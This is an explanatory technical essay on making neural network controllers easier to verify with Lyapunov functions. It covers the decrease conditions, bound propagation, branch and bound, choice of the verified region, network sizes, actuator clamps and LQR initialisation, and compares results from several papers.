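# Making neural controllers easier to verify during joint training with a Lyapunov function

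## What has to be proved, and how the controller affects the difficulty of the proof

A controller is a rule that takes the current state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and returns an action, such as a motor torque. In a neural controller, the rule is a neural network. Engineers can train such a network to behave very well in simulation, but simulation covers only the starting states they try, while a proof of stability covers every state in a region. The standard tool for such proofs is the Lyapunov function, which dates back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892. It assigns each state a number that falls as the system moves and reaches zero only at the target.

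Finding a Lyapunov function for a neural controller is hard, and so is checking it. Researchers often use joint training, which adjusts the controller's weights and the Lyapunov function's parameters in the same run. This gives them some control over how hard the proof will be.

### The Lyapunov conditions

A model of a physical system can treat time as continuous or as a series of steps, and the Lyapunov conditions are simpler to state for steps. If x(t) is the state at step t and u(x) is the controller's action in state x, the system moves by

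x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t))),

where f is a known model of the physics. The state is a list of numbers. A drone that moves in a vertical plane, a common test case under the name "2D quadrotor", has six of them: two positions, a tilt angle and the rates at which those three change. The target x* is a state at which the controlled system stays put.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier behind several recent results, give three requirements for a Lyapunov function V on a set S of states that contains the target:

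- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S;
- V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −κV(x(t)) for every x(t) in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The last line is the decrease condition. Moving V(x(t)) to the other side gives V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)), so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V is at most about half a percent of its starting value after fifty steps. Since V is zero only at the target, the state approaches the target as V shrinks towards zero.

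All of this depends on the state never leaving S, because V has not been shown to decrease outside S. The usual way to guarantee this is to choose a box B of states in advance, called the region of interest, and a threshold ρ. S is then the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ, which is a sublevel set of V. If V decreases at each step, it stays below ρ, so the state stays in S as long as it also stays in B. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges. S is a verified region of attraction, the part of that set covered by the proof.

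A small S is easier to verify but gives a weaker guarantee. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out that training can satisfy the condition vacuously by making V so large that it is below ρ at almost no state. Verification times are therefore hard to interpret without the size of S.

The first two requirements can be built into the form of V, so the verifier does not have to check them. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines V as the absolute difference between a network's output at x and its output at the target x*, plus a term that is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. This V meets both requirements whatever the network's weights are. The decrease condition still has to be checked, and it is harder because the controller's output goes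 into f, f's output goes into V, and V at the old state is subtracted from the result. The formula given to the verifier must also restrict this check to the sublevel set and rule out steps that leave the box.

In continuous time, the system follows dx/dt = f(x, u(x)), and the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) ≤ −κV(x), where the gradient ∇V is the vector of V's slopes along each state variable. V must now be differentiable, and the verifier must bound its gradient as well as its value. The proof must also show that the motion points inward wherever the sublevel set meets a face of the box.

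### What a verifier computes

Sampling states cannot prove the decrease condition, because there are always untested states between the samples. A verifier instead computes a guaranteed upper bound on V(x(t+1)) − (1 − κ)V(x(t)) over a whole box of states. If the bound is zero or less, the condition holds at every state in the box. If the bound is positive, either the condition fails somewhere in the box, or it holds and the bound is too loose to show it. Much of the difficulty of verification comes from the second case.

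Interval bounds are the limits that take the least computation. The verifier gives each quantity in the calculation a lowest and a highest possible value, and computes these ranges one operation at a time. For a network layer with weights W and biases b, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, write the range by its centre and its radius. The centre goes through the layer as an ordinary input would, and the radius is multiplied by |W|, which is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. Taking absolute values loses precision. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a short example of how interval bounds lose precision, the function x − x for x in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats the two x's separately and returns [−1, 1], although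 the function equals zero everywhere.

Linear bounds fix much of this. Instead of two numbers, the verifier keeps two linear functions of the input, one below the true value and one above, so x − x comes out as exactly zero. But each nonlinear operation needs a pair of lines to bound it. In most controllers that operation is the ReLU, which outputs its input z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

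Suppose the verifier has established that z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit outputs z, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. A straight line describes the unit exactly in both cases. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable and no single line describes it exactly. For the upper bound, Li and colleagues use the chord u(z − l)/(u − l), which runs from zero at z = l to u at z = u. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

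If a ReLU's input z lies in [−1, 3], the chord is 0.75z + 0.75. It equals the ReLU's output at both ends of the range and is furthest above it at z = 0, where the gap is 0.75. The lower line 0.75z is too low by 0.75 at both ends and by less everywhere in between. The relaxation is therefore loose by at most 0.75, and it would be exact if z were always positive. For a general range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the gap at z = 0 is −ul/(u − l), which grows in proportion as the range is scaled up. For [−10, 30] it is 7.5, so loose bounds in one layer produce bigger gaps in the next.

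When the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, cutting the box in two and bounding each half separately. In the example just given, a cut at z = 0 removes the gap, since the unit is stable on either side. The verifier keeps cutting the pieces that have not passed, either along the longest side or along the side where the linear bound varies most. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time. The run ends when every piece has passed, when the verifier finds a counterexample (a state where the condition fails), or when time runs out without a result.

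The computation a proof needs is roughly proportional to the number of pieces, which grows steeply with the number of state variables. If looser bounds require pieces half as wide in every direction, a six-variable quadrotor needs 2^6 = 64 times as many. Other verifiers split on the unstable units, giving a mixed-integer solver one yes/no variable for each, so their worst-case computation doubles with every unstable unit.

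### One control law, two networks

A network with two hidden units can represent the control law u(x) = −x, for a single state variable x in [−1, 1], as −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give [−1, 0] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is exactly the range of the law.

Adding two more hidden units, one contributing 9·ReLU(x) to the output and the other −9·ReLU(x), doesn't change the controller's output, because the two contributions cancel at every x. The two networks therefore behave identically in simulation and on hardware. But the interval bounds add [0, 9] for one new unit and [−9, 0] for the other, giving a total of [−10, 10]. Linear bounds are tighter but still not exact. With the best choice of slopes, they give [−5, 5] for the larger network and [−1, 1] for the smaller.

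A one-dimensional version of a system from Yang and colleagues, x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u, shows how this affects a proof. Under u = −x the state shrinks by a tenth at each step, so V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function. The verifier uses interval bounds and checks one piece [a, b] of positive states at a time. With the two-unit network, the upper bound on the next state is b − 0.1a. For V to fall on the whole piece, this must be less than a, which means b < 1.1a. With the four-unit network the bound is 1.9b − a, and the piece passes only if b is below about 1.053a. Covering the states from 0.01 to 1 takes 49 pieces with the two-unit network and 90 with the four-unit network. On the negative side the extra units output zero, so both networks need the same number of pieces. The pieces also shrink in proportion to a, so no finite number of them reaches the target, which is one reason verifiers commonly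 leave out a small neighbourhood around it.

Splitting the domain at x = 0 would let linear bounds prove the condition for either network, so the toy example overstates the problem for a stronger verifier. But all of its units switch at that one point. In a trained network with several state variables, the units switch along many surfaces, and no single split covers them all.

Baader and colleagues published a version of the same observation, using two ReLU networks that encode the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Interval analysis returned [0, 3/2] for one network and the correct [0, 1] for the other. The paper also proves that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain, and any desired accuracy, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are that close to the function's true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*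 (2020) extends the result to other activation functions. So for any continuous control law, some network computes nearly the same law and has tight interval bounds. The theorem leaves open how large that network has to be and whether ordinary training would find it, both of which matter in practice.

There is older evidence from image classifiers that training can make a network much easier to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to read handwritten digits and then used a mixed-integer verifier to try to prove that small changes to an image could not alter the answer. A network with standard adversarial training got 99.17% of test images right, and the verifier completed the proof for 19% of the images it tried. After the researchers added a penalty on the size of the weights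 and deleted the smallest ones, accuracy was 98.99% and the verifier completed the proof for 89%. The verifier had an hour per image for the first network and two minutes for the second, though the researchers tried the first on only 100 images. The two networks do not compute the same function, so the comparison is looser than the toy example, but the second network was much easier to verify and only 0.18 percentage points less accurate.

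### Certifying a fixed controller, and training both together

Often the controller already exists and nobody wants to change it, so only V can be adjusted. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. A learner proposes a V that fits the states sampled so far, and a mixed-integer verifier either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is added to the samples for the next round.

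With the controller fixed, Chen and colleagues can pose the learner's task as a convex program, an optimisation problem without false optima. They prove that the loop finds a Lyapunov function in finitely many rounds whenever the set of valid ones has some volume in the space of parameters. Joint training with neural networks has no comparable guarantee. But with a fixed controller, a better V cannot remove the looseness caused by the controller's weights, such as the [−10, 10] in the toy example. And if the controller fails to stabilise some part of the region, no V can certify that part.

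*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) was an early paper to train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. Each update changes both to reduce a single loss, the Lyapunov risk, which measures how far the Lyapunov conditions are from holding. Joint training can make the proof easier in two ways. It can reach a different control law, perhaps one that changes less from state to state, or it can reach much the same law with weights that make the network easier to bound. Published comparisons of verification time seldom separate these two effects.

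Ledesma Martin and Pauli find that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, so they start with a controller that imitates a classical linear one. Joint training also doesn't automatically make a network easy to verify. Shi and colleagues argue that the usual method of searching for counterexamples and training on them reduces violations at individual states but does little to tighten the bounds. Yang and colleagues trained this way and then needed 8.9 hours to verify a 2D quadrotor whose controller receives only sensor readings.

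Shi and colleagues also trained on certified bounds, which cut the verification time for the same system to 0.8 hours and made the verified region 164 times as large. I would be careful about crediting all of this improvement to weights that are easier to verify, because their method also gives the verifier the pieces that the box was already split into during training.

Anyone who trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together makes several choices that affect the proof. They first choose the stability condition and the box, which determine the states the verifier has to cover. They then choose the network sizes, the activations, the initial controller, the loss, and the states at which to evaluate the loss. Penalties on the weights, on the Lipschitz constant (the largest rate at which a network's output can change with its input) and on unstable units tighten the bounds indirectly,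 while certified training optimizes the bounds directly. After training, they run the final proof and repair it if it fails. They then still have to measure whether verification became easier and check that the published guarantee matches what the verifier proved.

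## Choosing the stability condition and the region to verify

Before training starts, researchers choose the condition that the two networks must satisfy and the box of states over which to verify it. The guarantee concerns the sublevel set S, where V is below ρ. But S changes with V throughout training, and most verifiers accept only a region with a fixed description, such as a box. Researchers handle this in two ways, and the choice affects how much the verifier has to prove and how large the verified region of attraction can be.

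### Proving decrease over the whole box

The older method takes two steps. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) first requires V to decrease at every state in the box B. A mixed-integer solver checks this by finding the largest violation, which must be zero. A second mixed-integer program then sets ρ to the lowest value of V on the faces of the box, which gives the largest sublevel set that fits inside B. In continuous time, *Neural Lyapunov Control* similarly counts any level set of V that fits inside the verified domain as a region of attraction.

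This method requires the networks to satisfy the decrease condition throughout B, even at states that get no guarantee because V is above ρ there. The minimum of V on the faces of B also caps ρ, however far the system's true region of attraction extends.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the loss with the two-variable form of the system x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u, again under u = −x. V(x) is x₁² + x₂², the box is [−1, 1]² and κ is 0.1. Each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and V by 0.81, which is below the limit of 1 − κ = 0.9, so the decrease condition holds on the whole square. The lowest value of V on the edges is 1, at the midpoints of the four sides, so the two-step method certifies the disc of radius 1, which has area π. But every state in the square moves to 0.9 times itself, which is still in the square, so the whole square, with area 4, converges to the target. The two-step method leaves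 out about a fifth of the square even though the verifier has proved the decrease there.

The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, which can fill less of a box as the number of state variables grows. An ellipsoid can fill at most about 8% of a six-variable box and 1.6% of an eight-variable box. Dai and colleagues noted that their verified region could be small because they fixed V before looking for its sublevel set, and they suggested searching for both together.

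### Requiring decrease only inside the sublevel set

Yang and colleagues replace the two steps with a single condition. For every state x(t) in B, at least one of these must hold:

- V(x(t)) ≥ ρ;
- V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)), and x(t+1) is in B.

The verifier still searches a box, but a state with V at or above ρ passes whatever the controller does there.

The new condition guarantees that the state never leaves S, which is enough for convergence. In S only the second alternative is possible, so V stays below ρ and the next state is in B, and therefore also in S.

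Yang and colleagues prove that the condition over B is equivalent to requiring that, at every state in S, V decreases and the next state stays in the box. In their example, S is the whole square for any ρ above 2, the value of V at the corners. Shi and colleagues later trained on the same condition.

On each piece of the box, the verifier tries to prove either that V stays above ρ or that V decreases. A piece where V stays above ρ needs only a bound on V. Pieces that the surface V = ρ crosses are harder, because only some of their states have to satisfy the decrease condition. If V also decreases a little way beyond the surface, the verifier can prove the decrease on such a piece without splitting it. If ρ is so large that the decrease fails just outside S, the verifier has to keep splitting pieces along the surface. The condition also adds two inequalities for each state variable, which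 keep the next state inside the box.

### Jumping out of the box

Yang and colleagues also object that the two-step method's sublevel set need not be invariant, meaning that the system could start inside it and later leave. In continuous time, the state follows an unbroken path, so it could leave the set only by crossing a surface where V equals ρ, and V cannot rise to ρ. In discrete time, the state can jump out of the box B without crossing that surface. Proving that V decreases over B does not bound V from below outside B, so a jump to a point outside where V is lower still counts as a decrease.

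For example, take one state variable, the box [−1, 1] and a V that is zero at the target x = 0. As x increases from 0, V rises to 2 at x = 0.5, falls to 0.6 at x = 0.75 and rises again to 1 at x = 1. As x decreases from 0, V rises to 1 at x = −1 and then falls to 0.3 at x = −2, outside the box. Suppose every step from inside the box halves V, and the step from x = 0.75 goes to x = −2. The decrease condition then holds throughout the box, and the two-step method sets ρ = 1. But x = 0.75 is in the sublevel set and leaves the box in one step.

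If the next state depends continuously on the current one, the objection requires a second valley. When the sublevel set is in one piece, moving the starting state gradually away from the target within that set also moves the next state gradually, so the next state would have to cross a face of the box to get outside. It cannot, because V is at least ρ on the faces and the decrease condition keeps V below ρ at the next state. The objection therefore matters for a neural V, whose sublevel sets can have several pieces, and for systems that move discontinuously, for instance after an impact, but not for a quadratic V on a continuous system.

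Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, had already closed this gap within the two-step method. They bound how far outside the box one step can reach, and set ρ just below the lowest value of V between the box's faces and that distance. A step out of the box would have to land where V is above ρ, which the decrease condition forbids. Yang and colleagues include this paper in their criticism, but its set is provably invariant. Because the search covers the faces and the region beyond them, ρ can only be the same or smaller than if it covered the faces alone. In the example above, ρ would have to be below 0.3.

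### What the change did for training

Yang and colleagues tested both conditions on the 2D quadrotor, over a box that includes tilts of up to a quarter turn. When they trained under the whole-box condition, projected gradient descent, a fast gradient search for counterexamples, always found some, so verification could not succeed. Under the single-step condition, they trained and verified the system. They saw the same contrast on a quadrotor that senses its height by lidar, where training under the single-step condition quickly reached a point where the search found no counterexamples. They attribute the difference to the whole-box condition, which requires V to certify every state in the box. That may be impossible for a box this large in six dimensions.

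However, Dai and colleagues had proved the older condition in 2021 for a 2D quadrotor on almost the same box, with a limit of 2.75 instead of 3 on the rate of rotation. They used a neural V and replaced the physical equations with a neural-network approximation, whereas Yang and colleagues used a quadratic V and the equations themselves, so the two results are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues also do not say how many runs or how much tuning they gave the older condition.

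Keeping the trained networks fixed gives a cleaner test. Yang and colleagues applied the single-step condition to networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code, and it certified a larger region for both systems they plotted, a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. Verification time is harder to interpret because both the verifier and the condition changed. It fell from 448 to 129 seconds on the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, and from 1,935 to 217 seconds on a planar drone, over a region that a coding error had shrunk. Times were similar on the two smaller systems.

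### How large to make the box

Neither condition fixes the size of B, and a larger box is much harder to train on. Dai and colleagues needed 20 minutes to train on a quadrotor box that extended 0.1 from the target in each position coordinate, and a day for a much larger one. They start with a small box, enlarge it in stages and begin each stage with the networks from the previous one. Yang and colleagues also grow the box during training. They prefer a small box that S mostly fills to a large box with a small S, because this reduces the verification work. To let S reach the faces, they set ρ to the lowest value of V on the faces multiplied by a factor greater than 1. A factor of exactly 1 would restore the two-step cap.

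Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, argue that the box is still hard to tune, so they use simulations to choose it. At intervals during training, they simulate the system from states in the current sublevel set and expand the box to the farthest states that the converging trajectories visit. On the cartpole, their verified regions had an average volume of 306, compared with less than 1 for earlier methods. They also changed the loss and the choice of training states, so this gain can't be attributed to the box alone. Verifying the cartpole took about 21 hours, and they could not prove the full condition for their six-variable systems.

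### The neighbourhood of the target

The decrease condition is hardest to prove near the target, however V is trained. V is zero at the target and stays zero there, so the decrease is zero too. In the two-variable example, V(x(t+1)) − (1 − κ)V(x(t)) equals −0.09 times the squared distance from the target. At a distance of 0.01 that is −0.000009, so a bound that is off by 0.00001 is too loose to prove the condition.

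Smaller pieces do not always help. For example, if a single state variable shrinks by a tenth at each step, with V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05, the condition is 0.9|x| − 0.95|x| ≤ 0, which is true everywhere. On a piece [−b, b], the best linear upper bound on 0.9|x| is the constant 0.9b, and a linear lower bound on 0.95|x| cannot exceed zero at x = 0. The verifier's upper bound at x = 0 is therefore at least 0.9b, which is positive however small b is. If the verifier splits the piece at x = 0, |x| is exactly linear on each side, the bound never rises above zero, and both pieces pass.

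Yang and colleagues apply this idea by changing the verifier's branching rule to favour cuts through the target. Shrinking a piece with the target at its corner scales down the true values and the looseness together, so a bound that is positive at one small size tends to stay positive at every smaller one. If every piece passes, the proof covers all of S, and every trajectory that starts there converges to the target itself. With several state variables, verification can still fail, because a neural V can have kinks along slanted surfaces through the target, which cuts parallel to the axes cannot follow. Li and colleagues say that Yang and colleagues left out a rectangle around the target, but Yang and colleagues mention only the cuts. If they did leave one out, their proof does not cover what happens inside it.

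*Neural Lyapunov Control* excludes a small ball around the target from verification, on the grounds that disturbances inside it are physically insignificant. Its SMT solver, dReal, searches for counterexamples only at states whose squared distance from the target is at least ε. The proof shows that V is positive and decreasing everywhere else in the domain, so a trajectory that starts in the certified level set reaches the ball. Once inside, it could settle at a point other than the target, circle or leave again. If it leaves, V decreases again, which confines the trajectory to roughly the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball, provided that set fits in the domain. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to the target, which the paper's definition of asymptotic stability requires.

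Another remedy is a fixed tolerance δ, which Wu and colleagues attribute to Dai and colleagues. V(x(t+1)) may then exceed (1 − κ)V(x(t)) by up to δ. Applying this inequality step after step gives

V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x(0)) + δ/κ,

as long as δ is below κρ, so that the state stays in the sublevel set, and no step leaves the box. With κ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, V falls to about 10⁻⁵ and may then hover there. How far from the target that leaves the state depends on how steep V is, so a small tolerance can allow a wide final region if V is flat. The test that Dai and colleagues themselves set out is stricter, since the largest violation must be exactly zero, attained at the target. A mixed-integer program can in principle meet it because it encodes ReLU networks without looseness, but the solver still works to finite precision.

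Wu and colleagues prove a weaker property. They exclude a small box of half-width ε around the target and require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ in one step from every state of B outside it. From a starting value V(x(0)), the system must reach the small box within about V(x(0))/ζ steps, because V would otherwise become negative where they have proved it positive. The Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the controller and V limit how far the system can move in one step from the small box, and so how high V can be afterwards. The system therefore stays in a sublevel set whose threshold is proportional to ε, and it returns to the small box repeatedly.

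This argument needs the controller's action at the target to be nearly correct, and the proportionality constant can be large because it involves a product of Lipschitz constants. The theorem also shows that a small enough ε brings the final region as close to the target as desired, but a proof for one ε does not show convergence to the target. They used ε = 0.1. For the cartpole, the verified box extended 1 in each direction, so the small box reaches a tenth of the way to each face. They describe it as 0.01% of the total, but its volume of 0.0016 is about 8% of the average certified region.

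Working in continuous time, Li and colleagues choose two thresholds c₁ < c₂ and verify the decrease condition only where V lies between them. They also check that the motion points inward wherever the outer sublevel set meets a face of the box. Both sublevel sets are then invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the outer one enters the inner one in finite time. This shows that the system stays near the target once it arrives, which a proof that leaves out a rectangle does not show by itself. Convergence inside the inner set remains unproved.

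The ring can also be extremely thin. For the 2D quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified the ring where V is between 0.2 and 0.2 + 10⁻⁵, which took about 58 hours. This proves that if V starts at or below 0.2, it stays there, but it proves almost nothing about convergence. A thin ring would not work in discrete time, because a single step could jump across it.

### Building the conditions into V

These remedies depend partly on how V is built. If V is not exactly zero at the target, it must have violations nearby, so the proof has to exclude some neighbourhood of the target. Li and colleagues have this problem because they pass a network's output through a sigmoid, which keeps V between 0 and 1 but does not make it zero at the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control* uses a penalty to train V towards zero at the target, and its verifier checks that V is positive elsewhere.

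Subtracting the network's value at the target makes V(x*) zero, but it does not make V positive elsewhere. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the target most likely lies inside one of the linear pieces. Unless V is constant on that piece, it is negative on one side of the target. Dai and colleagues therefore add the term |R(x − x*)|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*), where R is a trainable matrix built so that the term is zero only at the target. With R large enough, V is positive near the target, but showing that it is positive farther away still requires a separate mixed-integer proof. Wu and colleagues also have to prove that V is positive outside their small box. They make V zero at the target either by subtraction or by removing every bias from the network, which removes many trainable parameters.

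Yang and colleagues add a term of this kind to an absolute value, so their V needs no positivity proof, but the absolute value adds another kink for the verifier to bound. Any V of this form is at least as large as the added term, which limits how far training can lower V.

The controller needs a similar construction, because the target must be a state where the system stays put. Dai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues take the controller network's output, subtract its output at the target, and add the action that holds the system there. Li and colleagues found that the released code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* forced the action at the target to zero on a path-following task that needs a nonzero one. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and no V could prove convergence to it.

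V can also be a quadratic function with no network. Yang and colleagues use (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*), where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The middle matrix keeps V positive everywhere except at the target x*, whatever R is. They find that a quadratic V is often easier to train and interpret, while a neural V is more flexible. They therefore used a neural V for the two-variable pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle, and a quadratic V for both quadrotors.

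For a pendulum whose controller sees only the angle, they trained a neural V and a quadratic V under the same torque limit. The box for the neural V had about four times the volume. They do not report how long each took to verify, so the experiment does not show whether the more flexible V made the proof harder.

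## Choosing network sizes, activations and a starting controller

A verifier supports only certain operations, and its running time grows with the number of operations in the networks. Activations and layer sizes therefore have to suit the verifier. The starting weights matter too, because joint training from a bad start often fails.

### Activations

*Neural Lyapunov Control* uses the SMT solver dReal, which accepts tanh, sines and products directly. In continuous time, the Lyapunov function V must be differentiable, so it is a two-layer tanh network rather than a ReLU network, which has kinks. The controller is almost always linear, u = −Kx with gain matrix K. A linear controller adds no nonlinear operation to the formula, so the difficulty of verification comes from the system's physics and V.

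The paper cites earlier reinforcement-learning work as evidence that linear control laws are enough for many hard tasks. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the choice of linear controllers to the difficulty SMT solvers have with formulas that combine a neural controller, the physics and V. Even with simple controllers, the paper's researchers had to relax the Lyapunov conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal for a two-link robot with four state variables and a ducted fan with six.

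A discrete-time condition contains no gradient, so kinks do no harm there. Dai and colleagues use leaky ReLU units, which output y when the input y is positive and cy when it is negative, for a constant c below 1. If y lies between lo < 0 and up > 0, one yes/no variable β and four linear inequalities describe the output w exactly:

- w ≥ y and w ≥ cy;
- w ≤ cy + (1 − c)·up·β;
- w ≤ y − (1 − c)·lo·(1 − β).

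With β = 1 the inequalities force w = y, and with β = 0 they force w = cy. A mixed-integer solver can then find the worst violation exactly, as long as the rest of the problem is also piecewise linear.

This is why Dai and colleagues replaced the physical equations with a leaky ReLU network fitted to simulated data. The network's mean squared error was around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the 2D quadrotor. It was around 10⁻⁴ for a 3D quadrotor with twelve state variables, because a more accurate model would have been too large for the solver. Their proof holds only for the fitted model. When they simulated the 3D quadrotor with the physical equations, it always reached its hovering position, but the Lyapunov function V sometimes rose along the way.

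Bound propagation removes the need for a fitted model. Yang and colleagues extended the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN to handle trigonometric functions and verified the physical equations directly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, like Wu and colleagues before them, combine the two methods. They cut the box into cells, use alpha-beta-CROWN to compute linear upper and lower bounds on the physics in each cell, and pass these bounds and an exact encoding of the networks to a mixed-integer solver. The proof covers the real equations, but it can fail if the bounds are too loose.

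### Network sizes

The published networks are tiny by machine learning standards. Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues use some of the smallest in *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic*, where they balance a pendulum with five hidden units. In the table, "6, 4" means a first hidden layer of six units and a second of four.

| Source | System | State variables | Controller | Form of V | Verifier |
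|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Lyapunov Control* | Pendulum, path following | 2 | Almost always linear | Two-layer tanh network | SMT (dReal) |
| | Two-link robot | 4 | Almost always linear | Two-layer tanh network | SMT (dReal) |
| | Ducted fan | 6 | Almost always linear | Two-layer tanh network | SMT (dReal) |
| Dai and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 2, 2 | Leaky ReLU 8, 4, 4 plus a 1-norm | Mixed-integer |
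| | 2D quadrotor | 6 | 6, 4 | Leaky ReLU 10, 10, 4 plus a 1-norm | Mixed-integer |
| | 3D quadrotor | 12 | 16, 8 | Leaky ReLU 16, 12, 8 plus a 1-norm | Mixed-integer |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, path tracking | 2 | Neural network | Neural network plus a 1-norm | Bound propagation |
| | 2D quadrotor | 6 | Neural network | Quadratic | Bound propagation |
| | 2D quadrotor with lidar | 8, counting estimation errors | Neural network | Quadratic | Bound propagation |
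| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum, path tracking | 2 | ReLU, 177 parameters | Quadratic, or a network with 321 to 342 parameters | Mixed-integer with bounds on the physics |
| Abdelgawad and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 3, 2 | Monotone, 5 directions with 4 pieces each | Mixed-integer |
| | Unicycle | 2 | 4, 3 | Monotone, 6 directions with 4 pieces each | Mixed-integer |

The argument for small controllers is that extra units can add yes/no variables and extra layers can loosen the bounds. None of the experiments behind this table tested it by varying only the controller's size and timing the proof. Dai and colleagues name the solver as their bottleneck, but their clearest example of a network that had to stay small is the model of the 3D quadrotor's physics, not a controller.

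The controller is also a small part of what the solver has to encode. The decrease condition contains V twice, so for the 2D quadrotor of Dai and colleagues the encoding has 48 hidden units for V, 14 for the physics and 10 for the controller. Halving V would remove 24 of these 72 units, compared with 5 for halving the controller.

Comparisons between papers do not show how much controller size affects the difficulty of verification. Counting weights and biases, the pendulum controller of Dai and colleagues has 15 parameters, that of Abdelgawad and colleagues has 20, and that of Ledesma Martin and Pauli has 177. The largest took only a few minutes to train and verify. But Ledesma Martin and Pauli cut the box into cells before calling the solver, and within a small cell many units are stable and need no yes/no variable.

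There are also reasons to avoid very small controllers. The extra looseness in the toy example came from large cancelling weights, which a network with more units can avoid, and the tightly bounded network in Baader and colleagues' theorem may be a large one. A controller with too few units may also be unable to stabilise the whole region, and then no stability proof exists for that region. Training several sizes with the same loss and box, then timing the final proof for the same verified region, would take little compute on a two-variable system.

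### Actuator limits and the action at the target

Motors have limits, and a proof that ignores them says little about the hardware. Dai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both write the controller as

u(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, u_min, u_max),

where φ is the network and u* is the action that holds the system at the target x*. The clamp replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit.

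The offset −φ(x*) + u*, which makes the target an equilibrium, does not make verification harder, because after training it is a constant and amounts to a change in the last layer's bias.

The clamp does add nonlinear operations. Dai and colleagues write it with two ReLUs for each action,

clamp(z) = u_max − ReLU(u_max − u_min − ReLU(z − u_min)),

so a mixed-integer solver needs at most two more yes/no variables per action. On a piece of the box where the verifier can show that z stays within the limits, the clamp has no effect. Where z is beyond a limit throughout the piece, the action is constant, and any looseness in the controller's bounds vanishes from the proof. Only the pieces on which saturation begins or ends become harder.

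The clamp can therefore hide a badly conditioned controller on large pieces. In the toy example, a clamp at −1 and 1 cuts the four-unit network's interval bounds from [−10, 10] to the true range. The clamp does not help on small pieces near the target, because the loose bounds already lie within its limits. For states between 0.1 and 0.11, the bounds on the action are [−0.2, −0.01], about twenty times as wide as the true range.

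Tight limits also make the control problem harder. For the pendulum whose controller receives only the angle, Yang and colleagues limit the torque to mgl/3, a third of the maximum gravity torque for a mass m on a rod of length l. This is enough to hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of vertical. Earlier neural Lyapunov papers allowed 8.15·mgl, enough to push the pendulum straight up from any angle. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the same limit, so their pendulum results are weak evidence about proofs for controllers that saturate often.

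A controller that sees only sensor readings needs a further network, an observer, which estimates the state. The observer of Yang and colleagues predicts the next state from the physics and adds a correction,

φ_obs(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ_obs(x̂, 0),

where x̂ is the estimate, y the sensor reading and h(x̂) the reading that the estimate implies. Subtracting the second term makes the correction zero whenever the estimate is exact, so an exact estimate stays exact. Unlike the controller's offset, this term changes with x̂, so the verifier has to bound the observer network twice. V must also cover the estimation error, which doubles the pendulum's state from two variables to four. Verification took 94 seconds for this pendulum and 33 seconds for one whose controller sees the full state.

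### Starting from a linear controller

The usual starting point is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for linear systems. The engineer linearises the dynamics around the target and finds the gains K that minimise the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where x and u are deviations from the target state and action, and the matrices Q and R weight these deviations. Solving the Riccati equation gives K and a matrix S such that V = xᵀSx is a Lyapunov function for the linear approximation. The controller and V both work close to the target.

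Farther from the target, LQR's linear approximation fails and the actuators saturate. Dai and colleagues simulated the 2D quadrotor from 10,000 random states. Their neural controller brought it to the target from 9,996 of them, and LQR did so from 8,078. Many of LQR's failures happened because it commanded more thrust than the rotors could give.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* initializes the Lyapunov function's weights randomly but sets the controller's initial gains to the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) solution, because gradient descent searches locally and rarely finds a good controller from a random start. Training then adjusts the gains, and the resulting regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than LQR's.

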